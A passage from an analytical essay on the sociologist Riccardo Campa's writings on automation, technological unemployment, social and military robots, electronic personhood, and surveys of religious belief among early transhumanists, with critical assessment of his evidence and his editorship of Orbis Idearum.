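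Campa expects a difficult transition. Governments would first shorten working hours without cutting pay, and companies would threaten to leave. Countries might therefore have to withdraw partly from the world market until others had adopted the same policy. He thinks that a technologically advanced country with enough energy and scientists could manage this, unlike one that had banned AI. Companies with hardly any employees could no longer frighten a government with mass layoffs, and if they left they would have to move to more turbulent countries. But they might instead find a stable country with low taxes, and their departure would badly hurt a state that relied on their profits to support its citizens.

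Some people would still have to supervise the machines and might resent everyone else's leisure. Campa suggests paying them a salary on top of the citizen's wage, or requiring all citizens to do a few hours of civil or military service each week.

The article is not quite consistent about how to pay for the planned end of work. Campa defines this scenario by a radical change of ownership and warns that redistribution through taxes could destroy the robotic industries, but in his conclusion he accepts a "social democratic" version financed by taxes. Given his warning, the shareholding version fits the rest of his argument better. He expects an outcome between the best and worst cases, with large differences between countries.

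He described the goal more simply to the journalist Juha Matias Lehtonen in *On Transhumanism and European Left*, an undated interview that the Finnish newsmagazine *City* printed in part. He said that robots should replace people in involuntary work in every factory and office, and that everyone should receive a "citizen salary" to buy things and enjoy life. Anyone who wanted more money could still take a job. He called it nonsense that people worked as much as they had a century earlier despite much better technology, and he blamed a small group for keeping the gains. His two other priorities were slowing or ending ageing and replacing the meat of slaughtered animals with artificial meat.

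### The objection from history, and Marx

The obvious objection is that new jobs have so far replaced the old ones. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote in 2003 that if new technology destroyed jobs overall, everyone would be out of work by now, because productivity had been rising for two centuries. Economists call the belief that technology reduces total employment the "Luddite fallacy", after the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century.

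Campa replies that this argument is inductive, and that something can happen tomorrow even if it has never happened before. He is right, but this shows only that the pattern could break. His reasons for thinking that AI might break it matter more. AI can replace educated workers, so education may not solve the problem as it did in the past. AI also arrived with globalisation, which limits what national governments can do. And even when everybody can find work, wages can be too low to support a family, as the physicist and economist Robert Ayres had pointed out.

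In *Still Think Robots Can't Do Your Job?*, Campa also questions the historical record. He argues that governments have absorbed many of the people displaced by machines, through nationalised companies, military contracts and millions of public jobs. He describes some of these jobs as unnecessary and as a "permanent masked dole", and says that wars and the US prison population have also hidden unemployment. The argument has some merit but is hard to test. Societies also hire more nurses and teachers because they want them and can afford them, and without a way to tell these jobs from unnecessary ones, almost any public employment could count as hidden unemployment. Campa treats the size of the effect as a separate question from its existence.

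Employment figures alone can't settle the dispute. A low unemployment rate would show that most people who look for work still find it, but it leaves out people who have stopped looking. It also doesn't show whether the new jobs pay as well as the old ones, or what will happen next.

Campa's other answer comes from Karl Marx. In *The Idea of Automation in Marx's Theory of Technical Change* (Campa, 2017), an article in Italian, he reconstructs what Marx meant by automation and argues that Marx's ideas still help explain some industrial processes. In a second Italian article, *Disoccupazione tecnologica. La lezione dimenticata di Karl Marx* (Campa, 2017), he discusses the people who lose their jobs to technology.

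Campa credits John Maynard Keynes with coining the term "technological unemployment", which Keynes made familiar in 1930, but shows that the idea was much older. Marx took it from the economist David Ricardo. Ricardo at first believed that displaced workers would find other jobs, but admitted in the third edition of his *Principles* that machines could do workers serious harm. Marx gave the name "compensation" to the theory Ricardo had abandoned, which held that a machine that replaces workers also frees the capital that will employ them again.

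Marx objected that displaced workers crowd into other trades and push wages down there too, and that their old skills may be worth little outside their old occupation. He also argued that the unemployed form an "industrial reserve army", which employers can draw on when business is good and which keeps everybody else's pay low. Employers may even introduce a machine for this purpose. His example was the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine whose defenders openly praised it for disciplining rebellious workers.

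Campa particularly values Marx's attention to suffering. Marx knew that technological unemployment could be temporary as long as some industries had not been automated, but he found little comfort in this. He quoted a newspaper report from the crisis of 1866–67 on 15,000 London workers and family members in extreme need after more than six months without work. They included 3,000 skilled mechanics, so a lack of skill was not the explanation. He also described the decades-long decline of England's cotton handloom weavers, many of whom starved.

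This is Campa's best reply to the objection from history, and it works without showing that AI will cause permanent mass unemployment. Even if the economists are right about the long run, people who lose their jobs have to get by until then, and a citizen's income would help them. It is less clear that temporary hardship justifies nationalising central banks or giving everyone shares in robotic industries.

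Marx also gave Campa a way to criticise capitalism without rejecting machines. Marx understood why the Luddites had attacked machines but thought workers should take possession of them instead. Campa gave Lehtonen's left-wing readers the same advice, and told them to avoid the French economist Serge Latouche's idea of degrowth, a deliberate reduction of production and consumption.

### Robots as companions, soldiers and persons

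Campa has published articles and essays in Polish, but apparently no books. They include essays on Lech Witkowski and a piece, listed by the Lifeboat Foundation, on neurophysiology and *homo economicus*, the self-interested person of economic theory. His name also appears in a university record for a Polish text called *Humans and automata*, but the text is Patrycja Kumięga's 2016 review of his book.

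Campa's most substantial Polish article on robots, *Roboty społeczne i praca socjalna* (Campa, 2016) ("Social robots and social work"), deals with machines such as Paro, a robotic baby seal that comforts elderly people. The philosopher Robert Sparrow had called robot pets unethical because their owners have to deceive themselves about the relationship. The philosopher Russell Blackford replied that a limited amount of such self-deception is part of ordinary life. Campa suggests that dementia care could be a justified exception to the duty to seek the truth, because reducing patients' fear and helping them express emotions matter more there than giving them an accurate picture of the world.

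He also wants sociologists to help design social robots. Engineers write scenarios, or stories about how people will use a robot, and invent "personas", characters who represent different kinds of user. One team was developing a robot that finds its way through a city by asking pedestrians for directions. The team studied the age, education, occupation and languages of the people whom others approached for help, and found that it mattered a great deal whether a person was local. Campa points out that this is ordinary sociological work, and that engineers will need more of it as robots come into use outside factories.

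He is much more worried about combat robots. He told Lehtonen that a country could use very sophisticated ones to conquer and dominate others, and he listed this among the three greatest dangers of transhumanist technologies, along with unequal access and overpopulation. His solution was that peaceful countries should always have the most advanced technology. But most governments consider their own country peaceful, so this advice could easily produce an arms race. In *Humans and Automata* he calls a moratorium on military robots impracticable. He returned to the ethics of these weapons in "De Bello Robotico", a Studia Humana article about the systems used by the United States and its allies.

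Campa is also the main author of *Electronic persons* (Campa, Corbally and Rappaport, 2020), an article on whether machines could become legal persons. The Jagiellonian University's record credits him with 80% of the work. The article responds to a proposal from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee to create a special legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. It appeared in *Gregorianum*, the journal of the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, and much of it addresses Catholic critics who relied on Thomas Aquinas's account of human nature.

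The authors conclude that it is too early to give intelligent machines the rights of persons, but that people should take the possibility seriously because AI is developing quickly. They think biology and computer science seriously challenge the Thomist view, and they recommend the evolutionary ideas of the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin as a Catholic alternative. Teilhard's "noosphere" is a thinking planet, which in their reading emerges as humans and machines evolve together and could include non-human persons.

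Conscious machines would be a problem for the future Campa prefers. He began the 2014 article with Aristotle's remark that masters would not need slaves if tools could work by themselves, and his ideal was a society in which unconscious machines work for sentient beings. If the machines became conscious, his plan to end work would require other persons to work for humans.

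## Present post, journals and research on religion

As of 2026, Campa is a full professor of sociology at the Jagiellonian University, director of its History of Ideas Research Centre and editor-in-chief of the journal *Orbis Idearum*. According to his note in the journal's *Authors*, which lists all three posts, he now works mostly on the relationship between science and religion.

The history of ideas is the study of how concepts and theories arise, spread and change across periods and disciplines. The editors of *Orbis Idearum* are particularly interested in the social conditions behind these changes, which partly explains why the journal is based at a sociology institute.

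### *Orbis Idearum* and *Futuri*

Michel Kowalewicz of the Jagiellonian University founded the journal Orbis Idearum in 2013, initially with money from a Polish government programme for the humanities. According to its *About us* page, it appears twice a year, takes articles in English, Italian and Polish, and is free for authors and readers. Scopus, a large database of academic journals, indexes it. ANVUR, the Italian agency that evaluates universities and research, gives it a Class A rating in political philosophy.

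It is unclear when Campa took over from Kowalewicz. The earliest official record of his editorship is a university repository entry, *Orbis Idearum. European Journal of the History of Ideas* (2024), which lists him as editor-in-chief of the first issue of 2024. He was probably helping to run the journal well before then, since he co-signed the preambles to both issues of 2016 and wrote one alone in 2021.

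Campa is also one of the journal's most regular authors. He is the sole author of thirty articles in it, counting those listed at Orbis Idearum and his 2026 article but not the preamble, with at least one in every annual volume. They include his studies of Marx on automation and his history of technological unemployment. The research centre he directs publishes the journal, and Orbis Idearum Press published *Credere nel futuro* and the second edition of *Mutare o perire*.

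The length of this list is therefore weak evidence of how highly other scholars rate his work. The journal's main safeguard is double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. This should stop reviewers from going easy on the editor, but the editors don't explain in their public description of the journal who chooses the reviewers and acts on their reports when the editor-in-chief submits an article. Anonymity is also hard to preserve when an article draws on its author's years in Italian and international transhumanist associations, as the 2026 article does.

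This doesn't mean the articles are bad or that Campa avoided review. But the Scopus listing and the ANVUR rating apply to the whole journal, so his article in *Gregorianum* and his book with Peter Lang are better evidence that editors with no connection to him accepted his work. The first edition of *Mutare o perire* also had an outside publisher.

Campa is also "scientific coordinator" of *Futuri*, the Italian Institute for the Future's futures studies journal, according to his author note on AbeBooks. The note does not include a starting date or a description of the work.

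### Counting religious transhumanists

Many of Campa's recent articles deal with religion, including monotheism and war, the unknown god of ancient Egypt, and the theory that science grew out of magic. Critics often describe transhumanists as atheists who want to play God. In *Transumanesimo e religioni* (Campa, 2026) ("Transhumanism and religions"), Campa asks what the early members of the WTA believed.

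He begins with the association's official position. Nick Bostrom, who had founded the WTA with David Pearce, edited version 2.1 of its *Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003). The FAQ rejects religious fanaticism, superstition and intolerance, but allows that some kinds of religion are compatible with transhumanism. Hughes had similarly noted on Metanexus in 2007 that the WTA's declaration did not rule out religious belief.

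Campa then discusses four surveys. The WTA surveyed its members in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and Terasem, an organisation founded by the transhumanist Martine Rothblatt, paid for a survey in 2012.

| | WTA 2003 | WTA 2005 | WTA 2007 | Terasem 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular or not religious | 64% | 62% | 64% | 81.4% |
| Religious or spiritual | 26% | 24% | 31% | 18.1% |
| Other or don't know | 10% | 14% | 5% | – |
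| People who answered | 606 | 586 | 760 | 818 |
| Response rate | 26% | 36% | 20% | Open poll |

In 2007, 35% of respondents were atheists, the largest single group. Christians of all kinds made up about 9%, while 5% called themselves spiritual and 4% were Buddhists. Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Mormons each made up about 1%, or roughly eight people.

Campa concludes that early transhumanism was religiously plural. The surveys show that the movement was not only for atheists, but not that a third of its members were religious. The WTA sent the 2007 questionnaire to all 4,642 members and reached 3,737 working addresses. Only a fifth of those people replied, and religious members may have been more or less likely to do so than others. Still, 31% of the 760 respondents is about 236 people, so even if every member who didn't answer was secular, about 5% of the membership was religious or spiritual.

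Campa also notes the rise from 24% in 2005 to 31% in 2007. Over those two years, the share of people who chose "none of the above" or "don't know" fell, while the secular share did not. Campa thinks some of these people found a suitable answer once the WTA had added "pantheist", "Mormon" and "transhumanist" to the list. Each of these drew about 1%, so they could directly account for around three of the seven points. The rest may be a real change, or it may only reflect who replied, since the response rate had dropped from 36% to 20%.

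The Terasem result is hardly comparable with the others, though it looks like a sharp decline in religion. Pellissier (2012), in *Transhumanists*, describes a nine-day web poll that recruited respondents through social media, a transhumanist magazine and the IEET. One website's editor refused to link to it, partly because of the poll's methodology. Campa's abstract calls all four surveys "membership surveys", which is wrong for this one. The published results also have no category for people who are spiritual but not religious, so some of these people were probably counted as "not religious".

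Another poll from 2012, which Campa doesn't use, comes closer to the WTA's figures. Smith (2012), a critic of transhumanism, reported that 70.66% of the IEET readers who answered were atheists or agnostics and 29.34% were religious. The poll was probably small, because the percentages fit a total of 167 answers exactly.

Campa suspects that even the secular group included some believers. An agnostic may think nobody can know whether God exists and believe anyway, and a follower of "another non-theist philosophy" may accept the impersonal God of Aristotle or the deists. The surveys cannot show how many such people there were, as Campa acknowledges for the agnostics.

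His treatment of Jewish members is less careful. He compares their share of the surveys, between 1% and 2%, with the 0.2% of the world's population that is Jewish, and concludes that they were clearly overrepresented. But Jews are about 2% of the population of the United States, where, according to Metanexus, 45% of WTA members lived, so one would expect a share of around 1%. Campa is on firmer ground when he notes that "Jewish" can be an ethnic or cultural identity, so some of these respondents may not have been religious.

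Campa had already used the 2007 survey in the manifesto of February 2008, where he stressed that most members were not religious because he was answering the charge that transhumanism was a cult. In 2026 he stressed the members who were religious, which is compatible with his earlier statement but answered a different charge, that transhumanism was atheistic.

### The insider's evidence

The surveys show what people called themselves but very little about what they meant by it. To learn what they meant, Campa relies on the writings of religious transhumanists and on participant observation, in which a researcher studies a group while taking part in it.

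He finds that believers fitted the same technologies into different worldviews. Christian transhumanists saw a longer life as more time to mature spiritually and care for others, and many drew on Teilhard de Chardin's idea that humans take part in an evolving creation. The Buddhist writer Michael LaTorra accepted that technology could make life longer and more pleasant, but considered this a lesser achievement than nirvana, because only spiritual practice could end suffering completely. Pantheists, who identify nature with the divine, saw human technology as part of nature. This is close to Campa's argument in the manifesto that nothing technology does can be unnatural.

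Some of these believers had their own organisations. Lincoln Cannon and others founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006. At the end of 2010 it had 120 members, 77% of whom identified as theists (Mormon Transhumanist Association, 2011). Campa puts its present membership at more than a thousand. A broader Christian Transhumanist Association followed in the mid-2010s.

Religious transhumanists existed, but they were probably unusual among believers. In *The Transhuman Heresy*, Bainbridge (2005) reported from a pilot questionnaire that highly religious people reacted less favourably to several kinds of technological enhancement. Campa cites this article as earlier sociological work but does not discuss the result. His own figures are consistent with it, since Christians are about a third of humanity but only about a tenth of the transhumanists surveyed.

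Other scholars reject the opposition between transhumanism and religion for a different reason. Sherbert (2024), in a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, argues that transhumanism is Christian ideology surviving in secular and scientific form. Campa's surveys can't test this, because a respondent could repeat Christian patterns of thought and still identify as an atheist.

The participant observation is the hardest part of the article to check. Campa was on the WTA's board when the association ran the 2007 survey, and Hughes, who compiled the results, was its executive director. Campa admits that an insider may be biased, but he replies with an argument from Merton's 1972 essay on insiders and outsiders. Insiders understand things that are hard to see from outside, but their involvement can distort their judgement. Outsiders have more distance, but they can misunderstand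 a group or start out hostile to it. Neither position guarantees objectivity, so researchers need rigorous method, honesty and a willingness to test their own interpretations.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a transhumanist should not study transhumanism, but a weaker defence of this particular study, because Merton's standard requires a method that other people can examine. Campa reports remarks he often heard, such as the objection to mind uploading that "that wouldn't be you", but he doesn't say how many people he observed or how he recorded their remarks. Readers therefore have to trust his observations, although they can recalculate the survey figures.

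### Life extension, immortality and the Vatican

Campa's other main conclusion is that most early transhumanists wanted radical life extension and only a minority pursued technological immortality. Life extension means slowing or reversing ageing, so that people live much longer but can still die of illness or in accidents. Immortality would mean not dying at all, perhaps by transferring the mind to a machine.

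He first supports this with the *Transhumanist FAQ*, which warned that living forever might be impossible even in ideal conditions because of the physical universe's limits. He also argues that members whose religion promised an afterlife did not need a technological replacement for it. Many atheists had doubts too. Some thought a digital copy would be a different person, and even a successful transfer would leave the mind dependent on hardware that can wear out or break.

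But Campa uses only the Terasem survey's question on religion, and other answers do not fit his conclusion. Pellissier reports that 80.4% of respondents named radical life extension among their top ambitions and 72.3% named immortality. In a separate article on the same survey, IEET gave the share who wanted immortality as 76.2%. Only 3.7% rejected it because they preferred an afterlife. Even if all of those people were religious, they would be about a fifth of the religious respondents.

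The comments show that many people understood "immortality" loosely. Several wanted to live for as long as they chose, and one preferred "indefinitely long life" because "immortality" sounded too absolute. People can also want something without expecting it, which may be why only 7% of WTA members believed in earthly immortality, according to the manifesto. The Terasem answers still make it hard to describe immortality as a minority interest, though they don't prove that three-quarters of transhumanists hoped to live literally forever.

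Campa associates the minority with singularitarianism, the belief in a coming Singularity. The evidence on its size is mixed. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, noted that almost a third of respondents to the WTA's 2007 survey expected technology to cause an abrupt, cataclysmic change in society by 2040, which would fit a minority. But Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, reported a survey in which almost half of respondents supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism to some extent, and a quarter supported only transhumanism. On those figures, nearly two-thirds of transhumanism's supporters also had some sympathy for singularitarianism. Campa says he cannot estimate how many atheist transhumanists hoped for a longer life and how many for a machine existence. His distinction is correct for the WTA's official doctrine, but he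 hasn't shown that most members shared it.

Campa uses the distinction to answer two Vatican documents from 2026: *Quo vadis humanitas?*, by the Catholic Church's International Theological Commission, and *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. He objects that both documents often equate transhumanism with a desire for earthly immortality. He concedes that some transhumanists have encouraged this impression and that it makes good headlines. But he thinks critics should start from a movement's official principles and check them against evidence about its members, instead of generalising from individual authors.

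Campa is more favourable to the pope than to the commission. Leo compares transhumanism to an archipelago, with separate conceptual islands in a common sea of assumptions. Campa welcomes this as recognition that transhumanists disagree with one another, and he finds no such caution in the commission's text. But the comparison can also be used to answer Campa, because people who disagree about immortality may still share the assumptions that the Church rejects.

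The surveys are also old, and Campa warns that they may not represent transhumanists today. He says he knows of no recent ones of similar size and design. They can correct a mistaken account of the WTA's early years, but they can't show what transhumanists wanted in 2026. He also cites Paolo Gamberini's complaint, which doesn't depend on the surveys, that the commission ignored Teilhard, whom both Christian transhumanist associations quote.
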